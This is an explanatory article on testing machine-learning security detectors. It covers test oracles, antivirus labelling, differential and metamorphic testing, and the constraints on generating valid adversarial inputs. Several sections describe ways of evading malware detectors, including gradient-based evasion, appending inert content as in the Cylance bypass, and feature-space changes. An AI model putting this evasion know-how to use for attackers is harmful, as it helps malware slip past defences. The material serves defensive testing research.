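# Testing machine-learning security systems: generated inputs, coverage and the limits of automation

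## What learning-based security systems are and why they need their own tests

A learning-based security system is a security tool that bases its decisions at least partly on a model trained from data. Spam filters are the most familiar example. Malware detectors, which look for harmful programs, and intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, increasingly work the same way. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) also includes systems that search for software vulnerabilities or analyse compiled code. Older security tools rely mainly on signatures, which are rules an analyst writes to match a known threat after studying it. In a learning-based system, a training algorithm derives the decisive rule from labelled examples, often a great many, and stores it as a large set of numbers that no engineer can usefully read line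 by line.

Ordinary software tests check the code that people wrote, and a machine-learning malware detector can pass all of them while missing most malware. Researchers have therefore proposed tests for learning-based security systems, with tools that generate new inputs, check whether the system's outputs are correct, and estimate how much of its behaviour the tests cover.

### One file through a malware detector

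Suppose someone emails an employee a small Windows program. Before delivering the message, the mail server passes a copy of the attachment to a detector, the part of the security system that labels an input malicious or benign.

The first step is feature extraction, in which ordinary code computes a fixed list of numbers from the file. The list may have several thousand entries and includes the file's size, how random its bytes look, and whether it imports certain operating system functions. The model receives only these numbers. Engineers call the set of all possible lists the feature space. If a harmless file and a harmful one yield the same list, the detector has to give both the same label, however good the model is.

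The model then turns the list into a score. In the simplest case, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A neural network repeats a similar calculation many times, in layers. The detector then compares the score with a threshold. If the attachment scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.90, the verdict (the label a detector gives to one input) is benign, and the mail server delivers the message. With a threshold of 0.80, the same model would have labeled the same file malicious and the detector would have raised an alert.

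Beaugnon and Chifflier (2018), in a paper from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, distinguish the security administrators who set up detection methods from the security operators who work with the resulting alerts. They also describe detection systems as running several methods in parallel, including signatures, so the model's verdict need not be the only evidence against a file. That verdict may still determine whether an operator looks at an email attachment, because no one will if neither the model nor any other method flags it.

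The weights come from training data, a collection of labelled files. The training algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels reasonably well. Because a model can fit the files it was trained on and fail on others, developers set aside part of the collection as held-out test data and measure the finished model on that. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, lists a further portion, validation data, for tuning the learning algorithm's settings.

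Keeping training and test data separate is difficult. Arp and colleagues looked for ten methodological faults in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. One fault is letting information from the test data into training, which can happen as early as preprocessing if a researcher computes statistics over the whole collection before splitting it. Another is choosing the threshold on the test data, which gives a better result than the system can achieve on live traffic. Training a model on files from June and testing it on files from March is also a fault, because the model learns from data that would not have been available in March.

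### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a benign input labelled malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input labelled benign. The attachment above, if it was malware, was a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

How much each error matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector processes 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

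| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign files | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,989 | 998,011 | 1,000,000 |

The operators receive 1,989 alarms, and 999 of them, slightly more than half, concern harmless files. The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

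precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.001, the two terms in the denominator are 0.00099 and 0.000999, so precision is 49.8%. To make nine alarms in ten correct without losing any detections, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.011%.

The same detector looks excellent on a balanced test set. Given 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, it would produce 9,900 detections and 10 false alarms, a precision of 99.9%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading. In the earlier example the detector's accuracy is 99.899%, slightly lower than the 99.900% it would score by labelling every file benign.

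Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, lists neglect of this base rate among the field's recurring faults and notes that even extremely low false-positive rates are typically unacceptable because malicious events are rare. Arp and colleagues show that the ROC curve, a standard chart, can hide the problem. It plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and neither rate depends on how common attacks are. On artificial data with one class a hundred times as large as the other, their curve looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security uses. A single test score for a detector is therefore hard to interpret unless the proportion of malicious inputs is also reported.

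### What software engineers mean by a test

Proposals for testing detectors use terms from conventional software testing. *Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on building products with machine learning, explains many of these terms using a function that takes a date and returns the next one. A test case consists of an input and a check on the result. For example, given 31 January 2011, the function should return 1 February 2011. Other test cases cover less routine dates, such as 28 February 1900, which should return 1 March because 1900 was not a leap year.

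Whatever tells the tester which answer is correct is the test oracle. Here it is the calendar, and anyone can consult it.

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed, most simply as a percentage of its lines. If no test involves a leap year, the lines that handle leap years never run, and a coverage report shows that they are untested. High coverage does not prove the program correct, because a line can work for one input and fail for another.

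Instead of relying on hand-picked inputs, a fuzzer automatically produces large numbers of altered inputs, runs the program on each and checks for failures. Google, Microsoft, Adobe, Mozilla and Facebook were using fuzzing by 2018, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2018). Fuzzing works well partly because its usual oracle, the check for whether a run failed, takes no work to define, since a crash is a failure whatever the input was. But a detector that labels malware benign returns a well-formed answer on time without crashing, so this oracle misses the error.

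A regression test repeats earlier checks after a change, to confirm that the change fixed what it should and broke nothing else. Many teams have a server run all their tests whenever someone submits new code. But a change to a learned model may consist of new weights and no new code.

### Why code coverage and held-out scores leave a gap

A very small detector might score programs on two features: the number of suspicious system functions a program requests, and whether a known publisher has signed it. The model multiplies the first feature by 2 and the second by −1, then adds the results to get a suspicion score. A single test file runs every line of this code, so line coverage is 100%. Swapping the signs of the two weights makes suspicious requests lower the score and a publisher's signature raise it, but the same file still gives 100% coverage.

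The same is true of real models, which are bigger. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition in loops, and the weights, which the program loads as data, determine whether a detector is good or useless. Zhang and colleagues describe this as decision logic obtained through training. They also say that faults can occur in places such as the training data and the software library that did the training, which line coverage of the finished program does not help to check. Some products translate a learned decision tree into branches of code. Coverage would then show which branches no test had reached, but not whether a branch led to the right label.

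Coverage is still useful for testing the rest of the system. Feature extraction is ordinary code, often a complicated parser that must handle damaged files, so the usual tests and fuzzers work well on it.

The held-out score is a sound measure of learned decisions on inputs like those in the test set. If a detector catches 99% of 10,000 malicious test files, and those files are a random sample of the malware it will meet, its true detection rate is very probably within about 0.2 percentage points of 99%. This estimate depends on the sample being random. Suppose 5% of next month's malware belongs to a family unlike anything in the sample. The test provides no information about that family, so the detector could miss anywhere from 0.95% of all malware, if it catches the whole new family, to 5.95%, if it catches none of it. A larger test set from the same source would not narrow that range.

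Security data make the condition unusually hard to meet. Researchers seldom know the true mix of inputs, and Arp and colleagues note that only a few public sources of Android malware exist, so teams commonly combine files from different sources. A model may then learn whatever distinguishes those sources. They give the example of an intrusion detector whose training attacks came largely from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognise a range of addresses and score well on held-out data with the same pattern. They found such spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 papers. The world also changes after the test, a problem known as drift.

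Security systems also face opponents who choose their inputs. An attacker who finds one kind of file that slips through can send only that kind, and the 5% in the example becomes 100%. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) concludes that classical performance evaluation cannot reliably assess security because it leaves out the damage done by carefully crafted inputs. According to Biggio, previously collected data cannot adequately represent attacks on a particular model, so testers have to simulate them against the system they have built. A talk by sAIfer Lab (2025) describes two ways to get data for such what-if tests. Testers can generate it, if they can define the permitted changes mathematically or as an algorithm, or they can collect it in the wild under different operating conditions.

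### The proposal for dedicated test tools

In September 2012, researchers from machine learning and computer security met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The centre's workshop page, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), records a general uneasiness about using learning in security at all. Participants wanted methods that people could inspect and trust, with human operators helping to guide the learning. They also saw a need for a proper definition of security for learning algorithms, and for benchmarks to assess it.

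In the abstract of the manifesto that followed, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) observe that adversaries can evade learning methods by changing their behaviour, and that little research had produced methods with provable robustness. The open problems they name include attack detection, the analysis of malicious software and, for secure learning, "new formal approaches with provable security guarantees". The abstract does not mention test generation, coverage or test tools, so it does not support treating the manifesto as the origin of automated test tools. In the abstract of the companion report, Joseph and colleagues list security evaluation metrics among the subjects of the talks. Metrics and benchmarks give researchers a common way to compare systems, but a tool that searches for a particular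 detector's mistakes goes further, and proving that there are none is a separate task.

Benjamin Rubinstein, who attended the workshop while at Microsoft, proposed that further step after moving to the University of Melbourne. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended $98,532 for the work. Its grant page, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), promises "usable software tools" for evaluating the security of learning systems in general. The institute was already describing the project in 2016, before the page's date.

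Rubinstein treated two kinds of attack as optimization problems. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model mislabels it. Let x₀ be the feature list of a malicious file and f the model's score. The tester looks for a list x that makes f(x) as low as possible while staying within some permitted distance of x₀. If the lowest score found is below the threshold, the tester has a candidate false negative. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the goal is to maximize the resulting model's error. This problem is harder because every trial change to the data also changes the model.

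Projected subgradient descent can, at least in principle, solve both problems. A subgradient is a slope that is still defined where a curve has a kink. The method finds the small change that would lower the score fastest and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the permitted region, the method moves back to the nearest permitted point and continues from there. For poisoning, the tester reverses the direction so that each step goes up instead of down.

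Computing the slopes by hand would require a new derivation for each type of model, so the project planned to use automatic differentiation, so that one tool could handle many learning systems. This technique breaks a running program into elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, whose slopes are known, and combines those slopes using the chain rule of calculus.

The labour this would save was a large part of the case for the project. *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016), an article for the institute, reports Rubinstein's worry that existing tools were too theoretical and left security staff to understand the mathematics themselves. He wanted any company or agency to be able to run the software against its own system, find the weak spots and retrain. The article's demonstration uses faces, though, with the software altering one person's picture until a recognition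 system identified it as someone else's. A picture is still a picture after small changes to its pixels, but a small change to a program's bytes may stop it working, and a list of features that minimises a score may not correspond to any working program.

*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Rubinstein, 2017) found that adjusting the smoothness of one type of model could make it robust against gradient descent without a loss of accuracy. It also presented another way to construct the inputs. So when a tester's search finds nothing, the detector may be good, or the search may have been poorly suited to it.

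Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) presented another tool, CleverHans, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They offered this library of standard attacks and defences partly because researchers who test a defence with a badly programmed attack will overrate the defence. Interest grew quickly. Of the publications that Zhang and colleagues counted up to June 2019, 85% had appeared since 2016, including the one on DeepXplore, which generates inputs for neural networks. *secml-malware* (2021) introduced a tool specifically for Windows malware detectors. It supports white-box testing, which uses access to the model's internals, and black-box testing, which uses only its outputs. At the time it had only about 100 downloads a month, but its developers were connecting it to Counterfit, Microsoft's tool for testing machine-learning systems. Three years later Biggio was still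 calling for more tools to automate the debugging and continuous deployment of security models.

Each of these proposals needs a way to choose which inputs to test. A detector with only 1,000 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible feature lists, a number with 302 digits, and most of them don't describe any file that anyone will ever send. Nearly all tests on randomly chosen inputs are therefore wasted. Searching for likely mistakes finds only the kinds of mistake the search was designed to find.

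Testers also need to know how much of a system's behavior their tests cover, since a million generated files may be near-copies of one another. The percentage of executed lines cannot show this for a learned model, so researchers have looked for substitute measures inside the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a higher score on any of these measures goes with finding more errors.

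The hardest question is what a pass means. Goodfellow and Papernot argue that a test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, whereas security requires confidence that at most n exist. Yet they also write that a high score against a CleverHans attack conclusively shows that a defence is strong. This is hard to reconcile with their argument, because an attacker can use a method that CleverHans lacks. *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* treats the same problem in conventional fuzzing as one of residual risk, the probability that further testing would expose a vulnerability after n generated inputs have exposed none.

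## How a test decides that a verdict is wrong

A tester can check a program that calculates the next date against a calendar, but a malware detector has no test oracle that simple. Its developers want it to label files that nobody has examined, and the new files a tester generates have no known labels either. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output, and a fuzzer can alter a million files overnight, far more than any team of analysts could examine.

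Testers therefore use substitutes, such as taking labels from analysts or antivirus products, comparing several detectors, checking how a verdict responds to a known change in the file, or running the file and watching what it does. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristic devices that help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one. Testers have to know how each of these substitutes can fail.

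### Labels from analysts and antivirus engines

Given enough time, an analyst can usually work out what a program does by taking it apart. But time is scarce, and *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) calls the analyst who labels the data a bottleneck. For *Maat* (2020), researchers analysed 200 Android apps by hand, whereas the *MH-1M* dataset (2025) contains 1.34 million.

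For collections of that size, researchers usually use VirusTotal, a website that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines from different security companies and returns their verdicts. The researchers then choose how many engines must flag a file for it to count as malware. In *MH-1M*, the threshold is four. The team chose it by training a model on the labels from each of several thresholds and comparing performance. But a model's score measures how well it reproduces the labels, so it can be high even when the labels are wrong.

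Zhu, Shi and colleagues tested how stable such labels are in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). They had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for 396 days. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times. Roughly two-thirds of these changes were glitches that soon reversed, usually the next day. Only 1,352 files (9%) had no verdict changes. Most changes coincided with an engine update, but in 15% of cases an engine with the same version and update date gave different verdicts on consecutive scans.

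Combining the verdicts helps if the threshold, meaning the number of engines needed to label a file malicious, is sensible. When one engine was enough, the combined label of 41.6% of the files changed at some point. Requiring two engines cut this to 3.1%, but requiring 50 raised it to 45%. Of the 93 earlier papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could identify, 50 had used a threshold of one.

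A stable label can still be wrong. The same team made 120 variants of known ransomware and 236 harmless programs, so that they knew the right answers. They obfuscated 80 of the harmless programs, scrambling the code to make it hard to analyse, as some legitimate companies do to protect their products. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one of those 80, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The other 156 harmless programs caused almost no false alarms. When those 156 served as the benign files, any threshold from 2 to 15 engines worked well. With the obfuscated programs instead, the team needed a threshold of 45 to 55 engines to reach 95% precision, and even then they caught only about half of the malware. All the malware came from four ransomware programs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other kinds, but they show that a threshold that works well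 for one collection can work badly for another.

The threshold also determines which malware is included in the test. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) compares thresholds of 2, 4 and 15 and finds that the choice changes the sample and therefore a classifier's reported performance. A high threshold tends to select malware that most products already recognise, which makes the test easy.

Antivirus labels for a new threat may also take 20 to 30 days to settle, according to Ceschin and colleagues. In *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labelled a file malicious only if five products with no known business relationship detected it, and discarded files that met neither condition. These precautions are sensible, but a developer who wants to release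 a new model tomorrow cannot wait a month for the labels. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a final label, since Zhu and colleagues still saw changes after a year.

Some malware gets no detections. *AndroTruth* (2025), which takes its labels from experts' technical reports, includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine had flagged in the available scans. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) reports macOS files with no detections that researchers later linked to malicious behaviour. Scanning services also miss malicious websites. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that even the best services missed 30% of the study's phishing test sites.

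Labelling errors can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 files labelled benign, of which 50 are malware that no engine has recognised. One detector catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 10 harmless files. The test counts all 50 flagged files as false positives, a rate of 0.5%. A worse detector that misses all the malware and also flags 10 harmless files gets a rate of 0.1%.

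### Differential testing

Differential testing gives several systems the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It needs no label, so a tester can use it on files too new to have been labelled. It assumes that the systems are meant to do the same job and that they make different mistakes.

Consider three detectors, A, B and C, and three files.

| File | A (threshold 0.80) | B (threshold 0.80) | C (threshold 0.90) | Verdicts |
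|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document viewer | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.12 | A and B malicious, C benign |
| Game installer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 | A and B malicious, C benign |
| New spyware | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 | All benign |

On the document viewer, C's verdict differs from that of A and B, and its score is very different. If the file has a correct label, at least one verdict is wrong, but it isn't necessarily C's, even though C is the outlier. If the viewer is a harmless program that has been obfuscated, A and B may both have treated the obfuscation as evidence of malware, as many engines appeared to do in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

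The verdicts on the game installer show the same pattern for a different reason. C gives the file the highest score of the three and labels it benign only because its operators chose a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. One of the verdicts is still wrong, but the disagreement is not evidence of a fault in any model. The tester can limit such cases by first setting each model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on a common set of harmless files.

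The spyware is the serious failure, but the test does not report it because all three detectors agree. If each detector missed 5% of malware and the misses were independent, all three would miss 0.05³ of it, or 125 files in a million. If they all missed the same 5%, they would miss 50,000 files in a million, and differential testing would find none of them.

Real detectors are far from independent. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. Even if every product missed half of all new malware, 70 independent products would all miss the same file only about once in 10²¹ files. The new model that Joyce and colleagues trained also did worse on these files. It scored a randomly chosen harmless file above a randomly chosen malicious one about 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test set, and 4.6% of the time when the malicious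 files were the 6,315.

Models trained on similar data tend to share errors because the data has the same gaps, such as a malware family missing from a popular collection. If the labels come from antivirus engines, each new model also learns those engines' mistakes, so comparing the model with the same engines is a weak check. Shared features have a similar effect. Many research teams use the EMBER format to turn Windows programs into numbers, so none of their models can use information that the format leaves out.

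Some products are connected more directly. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines whose verdict histories were nearly identical on about 98% of the files. Companies license each other's engines, buy each other and exchange data, so the verdicts of two products with different names may not be independent. For this reason, Joyce and colleagues did not count related products separately.

Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, note that separately developed implementations can still contain the same errors, citing work by Knight and Leveson from 1986. They add that running several systems costs more than running one. When the systems disagree, someone also has to investigate. In one comparison of deep-learning libraries that Zhang and colleagues describe, 104 distinct inconsistencies led to the discovery of 12 bugs.

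The method works best when the systems should agree. Implementations of the same learning algorithm should behave alike on the same data, and in another experiment described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, comparing seven of them exposed 16 faults. Two detectors trained on different data can reasonably disagree, so their disagreements are better treated as leads to investigate. DeepXplore, for example, uses disagreement among several models to guide its search for test inputs.

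### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester who doesn't know the correct value of sin(x) can still run a sine program on both x and π − x and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong.

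For malware, a useful relation is that adding inert content to a malicious file should not change the detector's verdict to benign. Inert content is material that the program never uses and that does not affect what it does. If the detector classifies a known malicious file as malicious but the same file with the addition as benign, the second verdict is a false negative. One labelled file can thus yield thousands of test cases with no further labelling.

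The metamorphic relation checks only whether the detector's verdicts are consistent. A detector that labels every file benign satisfies it, and a malicious file that the detector missed before the change will usually produce no violation. In an experiment on image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues describe, metamorphic relations caught 71% of the bugs that researchers had inserted. Such tests take little effort to run, but Marijan and Gotlieb warn that writing the relations is laborious when a system accepts many kinds of input. Someone has to decide, for each kind of change, whether the right answer stays the same.

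Some programs check their own files and refuse to run if anything has changed, so adding seemingly inert content to malware may disable it. A benign verdict may then be reasonable, because the file can no longer do harm. The tester has to confirm that the altered file still works before counting the verdict as an error.

In *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with 23,184 apps, made six kinds of change and collected about 971,000 scan reports from VirusTotal. One change replaced the app's signing certificate, which identifies who signed it, without changing its code. Re-signing a malicious app doesn't make it harmless, but about a quarter of the malicious verdicts disappeared in the first scans. When the team used a newly made certificate, one engine withdrew 0.3% of its malicious verdicts and another withdrew 97.7%,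 apparently because it relied heavily on the signature.

When a harmless app is re-signed, it is less clear whether a malicious verdict is wrong, because a familiar app with an unfamiliar signature may be a tampered copy. After the team re-signed apps with a publicly available key, one engine switched from benign to malicious at a rate of 89.1%, and about nine in ten of those new labels referred to the key. Such a label is a fair warning about where the app came from, but it is a false positive if "malicious" is supposed to mean that the app does harm.

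Android will not install an unsigned app by default, so malware whose certificate has been removed poses no immediate risk. One engine dropped 90.4% of its malicious verdicts when apps were unsigned, compared with about 25% when they were re-signed. Meng and colleagues infer that the engine first checks whether an app could be installed. A tester who assumed that changing the signature must not change the verdict would report thousands of errors in an engine that was behaving sensibly.

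Other edits change what the program does. When the team emptied the apps' main code, the number of engines flagging an app fell by 53.5% on average. If all of an app's harmful instructions were in that code, the correct label is now benign, and an engine that still flags the app may be wrong. In one example, 29 engines flagged the original and six still flagged the emptied version. But some apps keep harmful instructions in a separate part written for the device's processor, so emptying the main code does not guarantee a benign file.

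### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to judge programs, broke the rule about inert content. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) says that the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a report on the product on 18 July 2019 without first warning the manufacturer. The researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, had added content to known malware and obtained benign verdicts. They reported success with all of the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

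BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as universal, saying that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. It acknowledged that manipulating one type of feature could lead the model to an incorrect conclusion. It responded by detecting tampering during feature extraction, preventing some features from weighing too heavily in the model, and removing the most vulnerable ones. It later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the result (*Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*, 2019).

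The two sides also differed on how often the technique worked. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the company's own figure as 50%. The difference matters for judging how serious the weakness was, as does the company's point about components, since another part of the product might still have stopped the malware when it ran. Under the relation, however, one working malicious file that is classified as benign after an inert addition is enough to show an error, and even at the lower rate half of the attempts succeeded.

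A tester could have checked this relation before release without labelling any new malware. Finding the weakness would have depended on what the tester added, because most random additions might not have changed the verdict. The CERT Coordination Center said it was unclear whether the patch covered all similar methods, and it expected no easy solution to the broader weakness.

### Running the file

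A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, in which a tester can run a suspicious program and record what it does. If the program encrypts the user's documents and demands payment, the tester has strong evidence that it is malicious without relying on other detectors' verdicts. Zhu and colleagues chose ransomware partly because its behaviour is easy to recognise, but they still found that running each variant and confirming that it functioned took a great deal of manual work.

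This oracle works only if the harmful behaviour appears while someone is watching and the observer recognises it. Meng and colleagues name two standard weaknesses of the approach: a run covers only part of a program's behaviour, and a logic bomb, code that waits for a particular condition such as a date or a command, can remain inactive throughout. A program may also behave harmlessly when it detects a virtual machine. Even when the harmful behaviour does appear, the observer may miss it, since spyware that uploads a contact list may look much like a legitimate backup program.

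Running a file takes longer than reading its features, and the sandbox needs the right operating system and supporting software. Some services seem to run files rarely. When Meng and colleagues submitted apps that fetched their harmful part only after starting, just one engine on VirusTotal detected them in seven days of tracking. Many of the sandboxes there checked the web addresses inside an app, but few appeared to run it.

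Harmful behaviour in a sandbox is good evidence that a benign verdict was wrong, but an uneventful run is weak evidence that a malicious verdict was wrong, so sandboxes are more useful for finding false negatives than for confirming false positives. Testers can also run an altered program in a sandbox to check that it still works.

### Files with no agreed label

Sometimes more evidence would not settle whether a verdict is wrong, because people disagree about what the label means. Adware, which shows the user unwanted advertisements, is the usual example. Meng and colleagues class some of it as grayware, software that is less harmful than malware but still a nuisance, for instance because it drains a device's resources or keeps asking for private information. Two companies may know exactly what such a program does and still disagree about whether to block it. *MALET & Katalina* includes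 grayware and hacking tools among its malicious labels, so a detector built to ignore adware would score lower on that dataset even when it worked as intended.

Dual-use administration tools are harder still. A remote-control program lets a technician repair an employee's computer from another city, and it gives an intruder the same access. The file may be identical in both cases, so a detector that examines only the file cannot classify both correctly. The correct verdict depends on who installed the program and whether they had permission.

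Counting these cases as false positives or false negatives makes the error rate depend on an unstated policy. Discarding unclear files, as Joyce and colleagues did, gives cleaner labels but leaves the detector untested on files that operators are likely to argue about. A developer can write the policy down, for example by blocking remote-control tools unless the customer has approved them, and test against that. Even without a policy, a developer can still test a metamorphic relation. For example, adding a few unused bytes to an adware program should not change its label, whichever label the company chooses.

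## What makes a generated test input valid

A valid test input is a real, working object whose correct label the tester still knows after changing it. For example, if a detector labels altered malware benign, that is an error only if the file can still do harm.

Well-formed images are easy to generate, because any grid of pixel values from 0 to 255 is an image. Small changes to a few pixels rarely alter what a person sees, but larger changes can. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five generators with 220 human assessors. Automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but the expected label was not always still correct. For example, if a generator turned a handwritten 4 into a clear 9, a classifier that labelled it 9 would be correct even though the test expected a 4.

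Changes break documents and programs more easily than images. A PDF contains an index of its parts, so a random deletion can leave the index pointing to the wrong place. *DMLDroid* (2025) notes that altering or removing a program's calls to the operating system can easily disrupt malware. Results from image research also may not apply to malware detection. In *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, He, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that tampering with the training data did not necessarily make malware detectors easier to fool later, although it does with image classifiers. They suspect the difference arises because real files are constrained and many malware features are all-or-nothing.

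### From a list of numbers back to a file

The problem space is the set of real objects, such as files or network traffic, and the feature space is the set of number lists that represent them. Feature extraction turns an object z into a list x, written as φ(z) = x in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). A tester can always compute x from z, but usually cannot work back from a changed x to a real object. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

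One cause is that extraction discards information, as *REPLICANT* (2026) points out, so many different files can share a list. Other lists match no file. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. The features include the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. Five connections of 200 bytes each make 1,000 bytes. If a search lowers the detector's score by changing the total to 700 without changing the other two numbers, the resulting list describes traffic that cannot exist.

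Gradient descent doesn't help much with generating valid PDFs. It can suggest a small fractional change to an input feature, but a PDF either contains a certain kind of object or it doesn't.

Even a feasible change may bring others with it. To give a program one new feature, a tester may have to add supporting code, which has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If T is the change to the file, δ the intended change to its features and η the side effects, then

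φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Suppose a detector scores a malicious program at 0.95 and flags anything above 0.80. The intended change by itself would lower the score to 0.75 and produce a false negative. If the side effects add 0.10, the modified file scores 0.85 and the detector still catches it. Side effects can also lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate their exact effect in advance for software.

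They also prove that a misclassified real file can exist only if the feature space contains a misclassified list of feature values within the permitted changes. Finding such a list guarantees a misclassified file only if the tester knows how to give the features any permitted values, as with the pixels of an image. Otherwise the tester still has to investigate whether a matching file exists.

The theorem also means that if no permitted list in feature space fools the detector, no permitted change to a real file will either. To rely on this, a tester must prove that no such list exists, not just fail to find one. The permitted region must also include every change that a real file could undergo. A limit on the total distance from the original, common in image research, can exclude large changes that do not affect what a program does.

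An alteration to network traffic can lose some or all of its effect when the traffic is saved to a file and read back in. This happened in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), where the researchers altered traffic in memory and saved it as a packet capture, a standard recording of network traffic.

### Four constraints on a change

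Pierazzi and colleagues group the requirements for a realistic change under four headings. Available transformations are the changes a tool can make automatically, which might include adding material but not removing it. Preserved semantics means the object still does what it did before, according to a chosen set of tests. Plausibility means a person inspecting the object would take it for a normal example of its kind. Robustness to preprocessing means the change survives any processing before the object reaches the model, such as a filter that deletes unused code.

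The table shows how these constraints apply to a malicious PDF and to a network flow, a summary of the packets sent between two addresses. The flow comes from an infected computer that is flooding a website with requests.

| Constraint | Malicious PDF | Network flow |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add, remove or replace whole objects, then rebuild the index | Change the size, number or timing of packets that the infected computer sends |
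| Preserved semantics | Opening the file still sets off the same harmful action | The requests still arrive fast enough to overload the website |
| Plausibility | The file opens in an ordinary reader and looks like a document someone might send | Sizes, totals and timing resemble those of real traffic |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives a mail server that rewrites attachments | The change survives the conversion of packets into flow records |

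Testers can write some of these conditions as rules. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) requires each record to name only one protocol, so a record marked as TCP cannot also be marked as UDP. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that packets have a minimum size and that sending more of them always changes the total number of bytes. *PLAA* (2026) compares the packet lengths and intervals of altered traffic with those of the original, and checks whether the altered traffic's rate still suits the attack. Traffic that slows from a flood of requests to one a minute is still possible, but it no longer counts as a flood attack.

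The constraints are not equally important to a tester. A file that has lost its harmful function is useless as a test for false negatives, however natural it looks. Plausibility matters mainly where an analyst will look at the file, so an odd-looking PDF that still does harm is a valid test of a mail filter that works without human review. Running the complete product, including its preprocessing, automatically checks robustness to that preprocessing.

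### The PDF-detector experiments

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured what developers lose by ignoring these constraints. Two of the four detectors in the study were structure-based, meaning that they treat a PDF as a tree of nested objects and record which paths through the tree are present, such as the one from the root to an embedded script. SL2013 looks for 6,087 paths, and its successor Hidost looks for 961 after merging paths with similar meanings.

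The other two detectors were versions of PDFRate, which is content-based. Its 135 features include the file's size and counts of certain keywords. One version used the numerical values, and the other recorded only whether each value was zero.

The team tested all four with EvadeML, a tool that alters real PDFs and uses a sandbox to check that they remain malicious. They defined robustness as one minus the attack's success rate. If EvadeML gets 84 of 100 malicious PDFs past a detector, the detector's robustness is 16%.

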